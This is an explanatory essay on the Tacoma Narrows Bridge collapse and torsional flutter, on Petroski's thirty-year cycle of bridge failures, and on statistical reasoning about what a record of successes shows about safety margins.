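Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, drew up the first plan for the Tacoma bridge. He proposed a span of 2,600 feet with stiffening trusses 25 feet deep, at a cost of $11 million. The federal Public Works Administration agreed to pay 45 percent of the construction cost, but required the state to hire a more prominent consultant. Moisseiff told the agency that he could cut the cost to $7 million.

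Moisseiff lengthened the span of Eldridge's design to 2,800 feet and replaced its 25-foot trusses with 8-foot plate girders. The design was already extremely narrow because traffic surveys could justify only two lanes. Eldridge had placed the cables 39 feet apart, which made his span 67 times the width. Moisseiff's main change was to the depth, which fell from about 1/104 of the span to 1/350.

The solid girders also had the disadvantage of forcing wind above and below the deck, whereas an open truss would have let it through, as The Engineer's *This week in 1941 failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* explains. A calculation of bending under traffic would not have shown this effect.

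### Warnings from moving decks

Engineers knew by 1939 that the new type of suspension bridge had a problem. The decks of the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge and the Deer Isle Bridge in Maine began to undulate in the wind soon after the bridges opened that year. Engineers fitted several bridges with extra cables, but they did not agree on the cause of the movement, or even on whether to run the cables from the tops of the towers to the deck or from the bottoms of the towers to the main cables.

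The deck at Tacoma started moving during construction. People drove out to enjoy the ride, and traffic exceeded expectations. The owners tried several modifications. According to Petroski, nobody seems to have feared that any of these bridges was about to collapse.

They had some grounds for this confidence. The federal investigators later found no evidence that the months of vertical waves had damaged the structure, although the stresses were sometimes high. But the bridge had not yet twisted, and no one could tell from its survival of vertical motion what would happen if it did.

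The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge had a fault similar to that of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge but survived. It was shorter and almost twice as wide, and its owners had time to add a stiffening truss and stays. Engineers later replaced the truss with fairings, which guide the wind around the girders, and devices that damp the deck's motion.

### How the bridge fell

F. B. Farquharson, a professor who was testing the design in a wind tunnel, was at the bridge on the morning of November 7, 1940. A second article by Griggs (2022) describes the collapse. The wind was blowing at 38 miles per hour early that morning and had risen to 42 by 10 o'clock. The deck was moving up and down 38 times a minute, through a total of 3 feet. Then the motion slowed to 12 cycles a minute and the deck began to twist, tilting the roadway 45 degrees one way and then the other. Officials closed the bridge, and the three people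 in the two cars on it crawled to safety. Shortly after 11 o'clock the girders buckled, several of the vertical cables broke, and most of the main span fell into the water.

A popular explanation is resonance. Small pushes can build up a large movement in a child's swing if they match its natural rhythm, and in this account the wind did the same to the bridge. A steady wind can produce regular pushes because air flowing past a blunt object forms vortices, or swirls, alternately above and below it. Farquharson himself wrote of an "intense resonant oscillation".

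The vortices would have formed too fast to match the twisting. For blunt shapes, the number of vortices per second is typically between 0.1 and 0.2 times the wind speed divided by the depth of the object. At 42 miles per hour, or 62 feet per second, an 8-foot girder would produce about 46 to 92 cycles a minute. The deck was twisting 12 times a minute.

The better explanation is torsional flutter, in which the deck's own twisting controls the timing of the wind's push. As the deck tilts, it changes the flow of air around it, and the new flow pushes it further in the direction in which it is already moving. If the wind were blowing but something held the deck still, this alternating push would disappear. A simplified equation shows when the motion grows:

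J d²θ/dt² + (c − a) dθ/dt + kθ = 0

Here θ is the angle of twist, J is the deck's rotational inertia, k is its stiffness, and c is the damping, the rate at which friction in the structure drains energy from the motion. The wind adds energy at a rate set by a, which rises with wind speed in flutter. A twist dies away as long as c is larger than a, but once a is larger, each swing is wider than the last until something breaks.

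A static calculation contains only k. An engineer could use it to show correctly that the deck would tilt very little under a steady wind, but not whether a would exceed c at 42 miles per hour. Stronger steel would not have changed whether a exceeded c.

According to WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, the twisting probably started when a clamp that held the north cable to the deck at midspan slipped. This divided the cable into two unequal lengths, so the two sides of the deck no longer moved together. Vortices reinforced the first small twists, and flutter then drove the motion. Flutter usually begins only in winds of around 100 miles per hour, but Tacoma's deck had so little resistance to twisting that it began at less than half that speed. Engineers still dispute some of the details, but Griggs notes that the deck's length, shallowness, narrowness and light weight are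 contributing factors in all the theories.

### The 1941 federal inquiry

Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941) submitted *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* to the head of the Federal Works Agency the following March. Griggs reprints their fifteen conclusions. They found that the materials and workmanship were good, and that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces, including wind, that designers usually considered. It failed because it was extraordinarily flexible and could absorb little energy from motion. They added that tests for rigidity under static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces. They doubted that the extra cables the owners were considering could have made up for such flexibility.

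Their second conclusion is the most relevant to Petroski's thesis. They wrote that wind had destroyed flexible suspension bridges before, but those bridges had been much shorter and lighter, and engineers had not realized that the same forces could affect a bridge the size of Tacoma Narrows. Yet Tacoma Narrows was far more flexible than any other long suspension bridge.

The board did not explicitly blame Moisseiff, who said he was "completely at a loss to explain the collapse". It also excused the two federal agencies that financed the bridge, saying they were entitled to assume the design was adequate given the consultants' experience and reputation. Eldridge, however, blamed the designers.

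Ammann was not a neutral judge. He had worked extensively with Moisseiff, who was his consultant on the design of the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge. The board's lenient treatment of the profession is therefore more suspect than its technical findings, since Theodore von Karman, an expert on airflow, also signed those findings and later work supports most of them.

### Had engineers forgotten, or did they not know?

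David Billington of Princeton revived the question of responsibility in *History and Esthetics in Suspension Bridges* (1977). He argued that the designers of the George Washington Bridge had assumed a deck could do without vertical stiffness, and that this assumption "led directly to" the Tacoma failure. The article drew a series of replies in the same journal. The dispute is over whether designers in the 1930s ignored knowledge their predecessors had or lacked knowledge that nobody yet had.

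Looking back on the suspension bridge engineers of the 1930s, Billington found "almost no recognition that wind created vertical movement at all", and thought that a preference for a certain look had replaced Roebling's knowledge of the past. The history of earlier failures supports him. J. K. Finch, a Columbia professor, reviewed more than a century of them and wrote, four months after the Tacoma collapse, that the gyrations there were not new and "had simply been forgotten". The last major failure before Tacoma was in 1889, when the Niagara-Clifton Bridge fell, so most engineers of the 1930s had not seen one during their careers.

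Buonopane and Billington (1993), in *Theory and History of Suspension Bridge Design from 1823 to 1940*, found that wind-driven motion was a primary reason nineteenth-century engineers adopted the stiffening truss. By the 1930s, according to WSDOT, designers thought of the truss mainly as a way to limit movement caused by traffic and temperature. A designer who believed this could use deflection theory to show that a truss was unnecessary, without knowing that the calculation covered only one of the truss's purposes.

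In the designers' defense, *Unusual Design Problems*, a paper on the replacement bridge, states that the first bridge met all the requirements of design practice at the time and was amply strong for traffic, temperature and direct wind. Nobody had a working theory of how wind could make a bridge deck twist itself apart. The 1941 board called for more experiments and analysis, and engineers spent years on wind tunnel tests before they understood the problem. Roebling's principles were also hard to apply, because they called for "sufficient" weight and stiffness without specifying an amount. The George Washington Bridge seemed to prove that one of his defenses was unnecessary.

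Both sides are right, but about different kinds of knowledge. Designers in the 1930s could not have calculated the wind speed at which Tacoma would start to flutter, but neither could Roebling, and he built bridges that stayed up. He needed only to know that wind destroys light, flexible decks and that weight, trusses and stays prevent this damage. The 1941 board agreed that engineers already knew enough to design a safe suspension bridge of any practicable span, and expected further research to make such bridges cheaper. Eldridge's design also supports this view, since engineers who studied it later told WSDOT that a bridge built to it, with its 25-foot trusses, would still be standing.

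The old collapses were on record, but engineers had come to believe that the danger no longer applied to modern bridges, so "forgotten" is not quite the right word. Fifty years without a major failure made that belief easy to hold. According to WSDOT, the best designers knew about the collapses but blamed them on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. The board thought that engineers had considered those bridges too small to be relevant. Petroski also allows for more than forgetting when he writes in *The Design Climate for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (2012) that some designers "forgot or ignored" the principles behind the earlier successes.

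### What success contributed

The success of earlier bridges was only one of the pressures on the Tacoma design. Expected toll income was low, which forced the designers to cut costs severely, and the Public Works Administration wanted a cheaper bridge. The deck was narrow because little traffic was forecast, and slender bridges were in fashion. Demand had also changed. STRUCTURE magazine's *Othmar Ammann's George Washington Bridge, NYC* describes how plans for crossing the Hudson became lighter as cars replaced trains, which would have happened even if earlier bridges had been less successful.

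The evidence that success mattered is reasonably good, though much of it comes from historians writing in hindsight. WSDOT writes that the George Washington Bridge made engineers more confident in lighter, more slender spans. The clearest evidence from the time is the board's statement that the federal agencies trusted the design because of the consultants' reputations. Moisseiff had earned his reputation by helping to design many of the country's long suspension bridges, but Tacoma was the first for which he was the main designer. His record took the place of an independent check, as Cooper's had at Quebec.

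The George Washington Bridge is the hardest case for a simple version of Petroski's thesis to explain. It went furthest beyond earlier practice, as it was built with almost twice the span of any previous bridge and no truss. It still stands, and it gained a second deck in the early 1960s. If large steps beyond experience were the main danger, it should have fallen, and Tacoma, with a span only two-thirds as long as the Golden Gate's, should have been fairly safe.

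The George Washington Bridge was protected by its weight, the only one of Roebling's defenses that it kept in full. Its success showed that a very heavy deck could be stable without a truss or stays, but gave no evidence about a deck less than one-fifth as heavy, like the one at Tacoma Narrows. A reviewer at Tacoma could have discovered the difference by asking what would hold the new deck still in a storm.

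## Whether major bridges fail every thirty years

The Quebec Bridge fell 28 years after the Tay Bridge, and Tacoma Narrows fell 33 years after the Quebec Bridge. Sibly and Walker noticed that all the landmark failures they discussed came at similar intervals.

| Failure | Year | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Dee | 1847 | – |
| Tay | 1879 | 32 |
| Quebec | 1907 | 28 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 33 |
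| Milford Haven and West Gate | 1970 | 30 |

The four intervals average 30.75 years, and each is within 2.75 years of that average. Brady writes that Sibly and Walker offered the timing as "a point for discussion" rather than a serious observation. They accepted that it might be a coincidence. Petroski went further and used the series to forecast a major failure around 2000, and later another around 2030.

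A real thirty-year cycle would help engineers judge when to distrust a familiar design. If the spacing is a coincidence, success may still lead engineers to cut safety margins, but nobody can predict the next disaster from the date of the last one.

### The generation gap

Sibly and Walker tentatively attributed the pattern to "a communication gap between one generation of engineer and the next", as Petroski quotes them in American Scientist. Thirty years is roughly the length of a professional career. Engineers who lived through a collapse design cautiously and remember why. After they retire, their successors still have the formulas and the good record, but may not share their doubts.

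Petroski (2016), in *"Good Enough" Bridges Aren't Good Enough*, adds that a long run of success makes engineers careless about construction and inspection as well as design. Complacency becomes so common that nobody notices or heeds the warning signs. After a bridge collapses, the public and politicians watch engineers closely, and engineers become careful again.

In Discover's 2007 interview *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*, Petroski added that failures tend to happen to standard structures, partly because the most senior engineers don't do the detailed work on them. This fits the Dee Bridge, which used familiar girders, but it fits the Quebec Bridge less well, because that bridge was record-breaking and had an eminent consulting engineer.

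Petroski also saw a parallel in literature. The scholar Franco Moretti had found that types of novel, such as the gothic, rise and fall in popularity over about thirty years, and he too suspected that the cause was a change of generations. But Moretti could not explain why generations would change so regularly, and Petroski admitted that the same question remained open for bridges.

Engineers enter and leave the profession every year, so a generation's knowledge doesn't disappear all at once. For bridges of all types to share one cycle, some event has to start it for all of them at the same time. A collapse might do this by discrediting one type of bridge and sending engineers to another. *Bridge into Troubled Waters*, an Alaskan science column from the Geophysical Institute about Petroski's forecast, describes engineers turning to trusses after the Dee collapse, to cantilevers after the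 Tay and to suspension bridges after Quebec.

Only the middle of that chain is well supported. The Forth Bridge followed the Tay disaster and inspired the Quebec Bridge. But Americans were building record suspension bridges long before the Quebec Bridge collapsed, and steel box girders developed rapidly only in the 1960s, two decades after the Tacoma Narrows collapse. The time from a type's first great success to its disaster also varies widely: 17 years from the opening of the Forth Bridge to the Quebec collapse, 57 years from Brooklyn to Tacoma Narrows, and about ten years for box girders. If engineers forgot the limits of a method in one generation, these figures should all be near thirty.

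According to the journal article *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures*, engineers seem to have paid least attention to past failures during long periods of rapid progress, such as the one in bridge building from the 1840s to the 1930s. That period includes the first three failures in the series and the design of Tacoma Narrows, so inattention could explain these failures without any cycle.

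### Could the spacing be chance?

The following calculation is original and does not come from Sibly, Walker or Petroski. Keep the first date, 1847, and the last, 1970. Let the other three failures fall anywhere in the 123 years between, with every moment equally likely. The four intervals will always average 30.75 years, but they will usually be very uneven. The probability that all four come within 2.75 years of the average, as they do in the real series, is

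P = 4 × (5.5 / 123)³ ≈ 0.00036

or about 1 in 2,800. The 5.5 is the width of the permitted band, 2.75 years on either side of the average.

The thesis concentrated on the first four bridges, whose failures form a less striking pattern by themselves. If the first and last failures are fixed at 1847 and 1940, the chance of intervals as even as 32, 28 and 33 years is about 1 in 160.

Odds of 1 in 2,800 would be strong evidence for a cycle if only three notable bridges had collapsed between 1847 and 1970. If there were more, a historian could choose from many sets of three, each with a 1-in-2,800 chance of being this evenly spaced.

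| Notable collapses between 1847 and 1970 | Possible sets of three | Sets this even expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 120 | 0.04 |
| 27 | 2,925 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 19,600 | 7.0 |

With about 27 collapses to choose from, one set as regular as Tay, Quebec and Tacoma Narrows should turn up by luck.

The real number is at least close to that. At least 25 metal bridges collapsed between those dates, including the three in the series but excluding collapses caused by floods, fires, ship collisions or war. Several were small, but others were as deadly as any Sibly studied. A suspension bridge at Angers, France, collapsed under marching soldiers in 1850, killing 226 people. The collapse of a railway bridge at Münchenstein, Switzerland, killed 71 in 1891.

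The total number of bridge failures was much larger. Aldrich (1999), in *Engineering Success and Disaster*, estimates that one in 4,445 iron railroad bridges longer than 20 feet in the United States failed each year in 1888 and 1889. There were about 24,450 such bridges, so five or six failed a year. Most did not simply give way under a train, and few became famous, but a researcher looking for 27 iron bridge failures could have found them in about five years of American records.

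One can also select well-known collapses that fit a cycle of about twenty years. Wind wrecked the Wheeling bridge in 1854, and the railroad bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, fell in 1876. An overloaded streetcar brought down the Point Ellice Bridge in British Columbia in 1896. The central span of the second Quebec Bridge fell into the river in 1916, Tacoma Narrows collapsed in 1940, and the Second Narrows bridge in Vancouver collapsed during construction in 1958. The intervals are 22, 20, 20, 24 and 18 years.

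A defender of the thirty-year cycle can reply that Sibly chose his bridges because they involved extrapolation, not by date, and that by Petroski's account the pattern in the dates appeared in the later article with Walker. That is a good reply to the charge that he searched thousands of combinations for an evenly spaced one. It means that only collapses caused by extrapolation should be counted. If there were just three of these between the Dee and Milford Haven, the spacing would still be remarkable.

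But deciding which collapses qualify takes a lot of judgment. The Tay is a weak example of extrapolation because its spans were ordinary and its workmanship was poor. Ashtabula is arguably a better example, since Amasa Stone, who had worked with William Howe, built it in iron using Howe's truss, a standard design in wood. Aldrich reports that 89 people died and that the top chord had a factor of safety of only 1.6, when sound practice required at least 5. But Theodore Cooper, later the consulting engineer at Quebec, thought the collapse taught engineers nothing new, so he would presumably have called it a plain mistake.

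If Ashtabula replaces the Tay, the intervals become 29, 31, 33 and 30, which fit a thirty-year cycle slightly better. If both are counted, two of the collapses are only three years apart and the cycle disappears. Sibly's criterion allows either choice, so nobody can calculate the true odds of a coincidence. A forecast is a fairer test because the forecaster can't choose among collapses that have not happened yet.

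### The forecast for 2000

In 1993 Petroski named the cable-stayed bridge as the type most likely to suffer the next major failure, around 2000. He based this on technical reasons as well as the thirty-year pattern. Cable-stayed spans were growing quickly, as suspension spans had before 1940.

The cables were also vibrating in the wind. Japanese observers found that rain made the problem worse, and engineers blamed the rivulets of water running down the cables and began adding raised spiral ridges to break up the flow. On the Dongting Lake Bridge in China, cables 10 inches thick swung by as much as 4 feet. The Pont de Normandie in France and the Glebe Island Bridge in Sydney both needed dampers, devices that drain energy from a vibration.

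No completed cable-stayed bridge had collapsed catastrophically when Petroski returned to the subject in 2004. One likely reason is that engineers had responded to the warnings. At Dongting Lake they fitted one cable with a damper filled with a fluid that reacts to a magnetic field. That cable hung almost still while its neighbors swayed, so they fitted dampers to the others. Petroski still worried, because he thought such repairs had persuaded the profession that it could control any problem after construction, even though nobody fully understood the aerodynamics.

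Under this explanation, the idea of complacency could still be right, but the forecast is weaker. If a collapse would have confirmed the cycle, and the lack of one means only that engineers took precautions in time, then neither result could be evidence against the cycle.

Petroski then considered footbridges. The Passerelle Solferino, an arched footbridge over the Seine in Paris, opened in 1999 and closed the same day because it swayed. London's Millennium Bridge, a very shallow suspension footbridge, opened in June 2000. It moved so far from side to side that people grabbed the rails. It closed after three days and did not reopen until February 2002.

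In American Scientist, Petroski concluded that these two closures fulfilled the prediction. He was less sure in a 2006 piece for the American Institute of Steel Construction. He wrote that the closure of the Millennium Bridge "could be interpreted as a major bridge failure", but also asked whether the real failure was still to come, a little later than predicted.

### How walkers make a footbridge sway

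The footbridges fit Sibly and Walker's mechanism quite well. A person walking pushes mainly downward, but also a little to the left with one foot and to the right with the other. The sideways force repeats every two steps, so its frequency is half that of the footfalls. Designers allowed for the downward force but ignored the sideways force, which had not caused trouble on earlier footbridges.

Footbridge engineers also had warnings. The Auckland Harbour Bridge swayed sideways in 1975 when protesters crowded onto it, and the Golden Gate Bridge did the same during its fiftieth-anniversary celebrations in 1987. The engineers generally considered these highway bridges anomalies. Before the Solferino bridge opened, 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to reveal dangerous vibrations, but the test did not prevent the trouble on opening day.

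Petroski gave the usual explanation of the time, that once the deck started to move, for whatever reason, people fell into step with it to keep their balance, and their combined push made it move further. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, published in 2021 by Igor Belykh and colleagues, used mathematical models of walking to show that the instability doesn't require people to walk in step.

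People on a moving deck adjust their footing so that they don't topple sideways. On average, these adjustments can push the deck in the direction in which it is already moving, even when everyone walks at a different pace. A simplified equation resembles the one for flutter at Tacoma Narrows:

M d²x/dt² + (c − Nσ) dx/dt + Kx = 0

where x is how far the deck has moved sideways, M is its mass, K is its stiffness, c is its damping, N is the number of walkers, and σ is the average push that each walker adds for a given speed of the deck. If N is below c/σ, a small sway dies away. If N is above it, the sway grows. Walkers may then fall into step, but as a result of the movement rather than its cause.

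The equation also shows why a bridge can feel steady with one crowd and unsafe with a slightly larger one, so a test with too few walkers might not reveal the sway. Engineers repaired the Millennium Bridge by fitting dampers, which increase c and so raise the number of people the bridge can carry before it starts to sway.

### What would count against the cycle

The Millennium Bridge is therefore a fair example of a neglected effect becoming important. It is weaker support for the forecast, which was about the catastrophic collapse of a cable-stayed bridge. If a closure for swaying counts as a failure, a historian would also have to look for similar closures in every other decade.

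Another candidate is the collapse of the I-35W highway bridge in Minneapolis, which fell into the Mississippi on August 1, 2007, killing 13 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a design error had left the bridge's gusset plates, the steel plates that join the members of a truss, too thin. Earlier renovations had also made the bridge heavier, and on the day of the collapse a repair crew had piled construction materials on the deck.

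Petroski's view of this collapse changed. Soon after it happened, he told Discover that 2007 "might still be in the range" of the forecast for 2000, although he had not studied the bridge in detail. *The 30 year failure cycle* (Brady, 2013) reports that he later argued the collapse did not fit the pattern, because undersized plates are not a new type of behavior. But in 2016 he named it alongside Tacoma Narrows as an example of the major failures that end a period of complacency.

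A flexible date makes a forecast much easier to fulfill. The intervals in the original series run from 28 to 33 years, so the next failure after 1970 should have come between 1998 and 2003. The Minneapolis collapse came in 2007, after 37 years. About 25 bridges collapsed between 1847 and 1970, or roughly one every five years. If collapses occurred at random at that rate, a forecaster who accepted any of them would have about a 70 percent chance of being right with the six-year window, and about 87 percent if the window were extended to 2007.

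Advocates of the cycle could make it testable by deciding in advance which collapses count. For example, they could predict that a large bridge of an established type will collapse between 2028 and 2033 because of an effect its design method left out. If none did, the forecast would have failed. A cycle also implies quiet years between disasters, so a similar collapse in 2015 or 2020 would count against it too.

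### Cable-stayed bridges and 2030

Petroski expected the next test of the cycle around 2030 and still considered the cable-stayed bridge a likely candidate for failure. By 2006 designers were planning cable-stayed spans of more than 3,000 feet. In 2004 he also said that concrete box girder bridges, which builders extend outward from each pier in segments, seemed to be near the limits of their technology. The test period, 2028 to 2033, had not begun by October 2026.

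Cable-stayed bridges have collapsed in the meantime. In January 2018, part of the unfinished Chirajara bridge in Colombia fell and killed nine workers. Investigators for the company in charge of the road blamed a design error in the tower. That August, a section of the Polcevera viaduct in Genoa collapsed while open to traffic, killing 43 people. The viaduct was built in the 1960s and hung from a few stays encased in concrete. Court-appointed experts found that the steel inside one of them had corroded.

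Neither the Genoa nor the Chirajara collapse resulted from the wind-driven vibration that worried Petroski. The Genoa collapse more closely resembles the one at Point Pleasant, where decay advanced in a part that inspectors could not easily see. Chirajara fell because of a mistake in that bridge's design, and its failure alone is not evidence that the accepted method was wrong.

If both count as landmark failures, they fit the cycle poorly, because they came 18 years after the Millennium Bridge and about 12 years before the next failure is due. Engineers Ireland reports that a new footbridge at Florida International University also collapsed in March 2018, killing six people. It is reasonable to exclude all three because of their causes, but the same rule must then apply to the Tay and Minneapolis bridges.

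### What usually brings bridges down

Even a real thirty-year cycle would cover very few bridge failures. The largest American database began after floodwater undermined a highway bridge over Schoharie Creek in New York State in 1987. The state's transportation department asks every other state for reports at four-year intervals, according to Wirkijowski and Moon (2020), in *Identifying Characteristics of Bridges Vulnerable to Hydraulic Hazards Using Bridge Failure Data*. In 2003 Wardhana and Hadipriono published a study of 503 failures between 1989 and 2000 that drew on this database. Engineers Ireland gives their breakdown by primary cause:

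| Primary cause | Share of 503 failures |
|---|---|
| Water, including floods and scour | 53% |
| Collisions | 11.7% |
| Overload | 8.8% |
| Deterioration | 8.6% |
| Design errors | 2.6% |
| Construction errors | 0.6% |
| Other causes, such as earthquakes and fire | about 15% |

Scour, the erosion of a riverbed by moving water, can leave a bridge's foundations without support. Design errors account for only about 13 of the 503 failures.

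The landmark bridges also failed unusually early, all of them during construction or within two years of completion. The bridges in the American study had stood for an average of 52.5 years, and only eight failed during construction. A 2015 estimate is that 128 bridges fail each year in the United States, or about 3,800 in thirty years, although many of these failures are partial collapses or cases of serious damage.

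The database has large gaps because reporting is voluntary. Some states reported no new failures even though other published sources show there were some. New York supplied 64 of the 503 cases, probably in part because it runs the database. Flooding along the Mississippi and Missouri rivers in 1993 also affects the result, since floods caused 75 of that year's 112 failures.

The ranking of causes depends on which failures are sampled. *Analysis of Events in Recent Structural Failures* (1985) examined nearly 150 major collapses and cases of serious damage around the world, more than a third of them bridges. External events were again a leading cause, but so were faults in construction and design. Wardhana and Hadipriono found that the engineering news media had discussed only 13 percent of the American failures. Major disasters attract more attention than small bridges lost in floods, so an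 engineer who learns about collapses from the press sees a small and probably unusual selection.

Past success could do more harm than the low figure for design errors suggests, because the database classifies failures by physical cause and contains almost nothing about the decisions behind them. Overload, for example, can begin with a decision made long after the design. Petroski notes that legislators, not bridge engineers, set the legal weight of trucks, and that Michigan allows some trucks to weigh 164,000 pounds without a special permit, about twice a typical limit of 80,000.

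Scheer found hardly any design failure that more detailed calculation could have prevented. The engineers had either never considered the danger that destroyed the bridge or taken what looks in hindsight like a gross risk. His finding agrees with Sibly and Walker's account of how established methods fail, but it does not depend on failures recurring at any particular interval.

If each generation of engineers grew careless toward the end of a cycle, the bridges built in those years should fail more often than others. According to Wirkijowski and Moon, Cook and colleagues looked for such differences in the American data in 2015 and found that no construction era was more prone to failure. This is a weak test of design margins, because water caused so many of the failures.

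A bridge's condition is a better guide to its risk. In 2017 Cook and Barr studied bridges that collapsed in New York State between 1992 and 2014. Of the 2,012 bridges that inspectors had classed as structurally deficient, 45 collapsed, compared with 53 of the 15,448 others. A deficient bridge was about six and a half times as likely to collapse.

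## What a run of successes shows about a leaner design

Engineers can look at a familiar design's own record, but they cannot judge the design by the date of the last disaster. A clean record is better evidence about another copy of the design than about a lighter or longer version, and the two cases need different calculations.

### Repeating the same design

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for records with no failures. Suppose n independent trials have all succeeded, and each had the same unknown chance p of failing. The chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which the run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

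(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 30 successes, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10 percent (9.5 percent by exact calculation), so a design that fails one time in ten could still produce a clean record of 30. Engineers would need about 30,000 successes to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000.

The rule is best known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication of an operation and might conclude that it never happens.

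The bound uses only the count, so it is not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that analysts should use whatever else they know, and that deliberately cautious bounds may cause problems in later calculations. One reason, given in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, is that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several bounds. If a bridge depends on ten kinds of connection, each with 30 trials and no failures, combining the bounds gives a 65 percent chance that at least one connection fails.

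Prior knowledge can also make a short record almost irrelevant. Suppose tests and experience with similar structures are equivalent to seeing one failure in 1,000 trials. Thirty more successes would lower the estimated failure rate only to one in 1,030.

Bridges also fit the rule's assumptions badly. Thirty bridges built from the same calculation share its omissions, so their results are not independent. If none of them has been through a severe storm, the design's strength in one is untested. Thirty years of service from one bridge are not thirty independent trials either, because the bridge has roughly the same strength every year. If it carried last year's heaviest load and has not decayed, it will carry the same load this year.

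### What survival shows about strength

An engineer can learn more from a record that includes the loads. If a bridge has carried a load q without damage, its strength must be greater than q, so the engineer can discard every lower value. For a proof-loaded bridge, one that engineers have deliberately tested with a known heavy load, Bayes' theorem gives

g(r | survived q) = g(r) / (1 − G(q)) for r > q, and 0 for r ≤ q

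Here g(r) describes how likely the engineer thought each strength r was before the test, and G(q) is the probability the engineer gave to a strength of q or less. The formula removes the weak end of the range and scales up the rest so the probabilities still add to 1.

Suppose a beam's strength is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 50 tonnes, and the beam then carries 20 tonnes without breaking. Its strength must be between 20 and 50 tonnes. The chance that it would break under 25 tonnes falls from 37.5 percent to about 17 percent, but the chance that it would break under 45 tonnes falls only from 87.5 percent to about 83 percent. Carrying 20 tonnes a thousand more times would not change either figure unless the repeated loading weakened the beam.

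*Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods* (2012) applies this kind of updating to a structure under a constant vertical load and a varying environmental load. If the structure survives its first five years, its calculated reliability for the remaining years rises. One failure mode, which depends only on the constant load, drops out of the calculation after the first year.

In the same calculation, the structure's calculated reliability goes down slightly if engineers also learn that it survived an unusually large environmental load in the fifth year. Surviving that load is evidence of strength, but the load itself is evidence that the engineers had underestimated the loads at the site, and in this example the second effect is larger. A bridge may therefore deserve more concern after a record storm, even if the storm did not damage it.

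The formula also assumes that the test leaves the strength unchanged, which was probably not true of the gales that the Tay Bridge survived before its collapse.

### Cutting the margin after each success

When a structure survives a known load, it shows that the structure is at least strong enough to carry that load. A designer who makes the next version thinner is relying on a guess about how much stronger the structure is than that. The following example is invented for this reference.

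A design starts with a factor of safety of 4. The factor it needs, given everything the calculation leaves out, is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3. After each success the designer cuts the factor by 10 percent. The structure fails if its factor drops below the one needed.

The last column of the table gives the chance of failure someone would estimate from the tally alone. It uses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of failure on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n successes and no failures. The original structure counts as the first success.

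| Cut | Factor before | Factor after | Chance that this cut fails | Estimate from the tally alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 0% | 33% |
| 2 | 3.60 | 3.24 | 0% | 25% |
| 3 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 4% | 20% |
| 4 | 2.92 | 2.62 | 15% | 17% |
| 5 | 2.62 | 2.36 | 16% | 14% |
| 6 | 2.36 | 2.13 | 17% | 13% |
| 7 | 2.13 | 1.91 | 19% | 11% |
| 8 | 1.91 | 1.72 | 21% | 10% |

The record improves with every cut, even as the next cut becomes more dangerous. The risk estimated from that record is far too high at the start, because the first two cuts carry no risk. By the eighth cut, the estimate is half the true risk.

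Once the factor f is below 3, a success shows that the factor needed lies somewhere between 1 and f, a range of width f − 1. The next cut fails if the factor needed is in the top 0.1f of that range, so

chance that the next cut fails = 0.1f / (f − 1)

The chance that the next cut fails is 20 percent at a safety factor of 2, 30 percent at 1.5 and 60 percent at 1.2. The next cut is certain to fail if the factor is below about 1.11.

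Each success is still evidence that the design needs a smaller safety factor than previously expected. The expected value of the factor needed falls from 2 before the first cut to 1.36 after eight successful cuts. But the actual factor falls faster, from 4 to 1.72, so the expected gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.36. Only about 36 percent of designs would survive all eight cuts.

The even spread from 1 to 3 is an arbitrary choice, and a defender of cutting could reasonably choose another. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the design has a hidden weakness and needs a factor between 2.5 and 3, and that otherwise it needs one between 1 and 1.5. The third, fourth and fifth cuts then carry risks of about 2, 6 and 3 percent, and the next four carry none. A designer who has safely reached 2.36 has ruled out the hidden weakness. But the tenth cut has a 21 percent chance of failing, and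 the designer could not have learned this from the nine successes before it. Success can justify further cuts if engineers know where the dangerous ranges are, which they usually learn from tests and theory.

Enlarging a design can be riskier than thinning it, because the safety factor it needs may rise too. If the needed factor rises by 5 percent with each enlargement while the designer cuts the actual factor by 10 percent, the effect is a cut of about 14 percent each time. At a factor equivalent to 2, the risk of the next step is then 29 percent instead of 20 percent. Past successes may not set a useful limit if the new design lacks the property that kept the old one safe, as Tacoma Narrows lacked the weight of the George Washington Bridge.

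### Smaller cuts, measurement and warnings

Making smaller cuts does not reduce the total risk of going from one safety factor to another. In the example, any series of cuts from 4 to 2 has a 50 percent chance of ending in failure, because there is a 50 percent chance that the design needs more than 2. A cautious designer who cuts 1 percent at a time faces only a 2 percent risk on the next cut from a factor of 2, but needs 69 cuts to get from 4 to 2, compared with seven cuts of 10 percent. Smaller cuts therefore produce a longer and more impressive record of success at the same overall risk.

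Measuring the margin changes the result much more. Suppose a test shows, before any cutting, that the design needs a factor between 1.4 and 1.6. The designer can make all eight cuts in the table at no risk and then stop. If the test shows that the design needs a factor between 2.6 and 2.8, the designer can safely make three cuts and knows not to make the fourth.

Engineers already measure some bridges in this way. *Finite Element Model Updating-based Load Rating of Bridges with Incomplete As-Built Information* (2026) describes tests on several small bridges, including those at War Branch and Flat Creek. The researchers fitted one span of each bridge with instruments that record strain, deflection, tilt and vibration, then drove a truck of known weight across it at controlled speeds and in different positions. Engineers can adjust a computer model of a bridge until it matches the measurements,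 then use the model to estimate how much load the bridge can carry. These tests give information about capacity that years of unrecorded traffic do not, but only for the failure modes tested, and driving a truck across a bridge in calm weather does not test for flutter.

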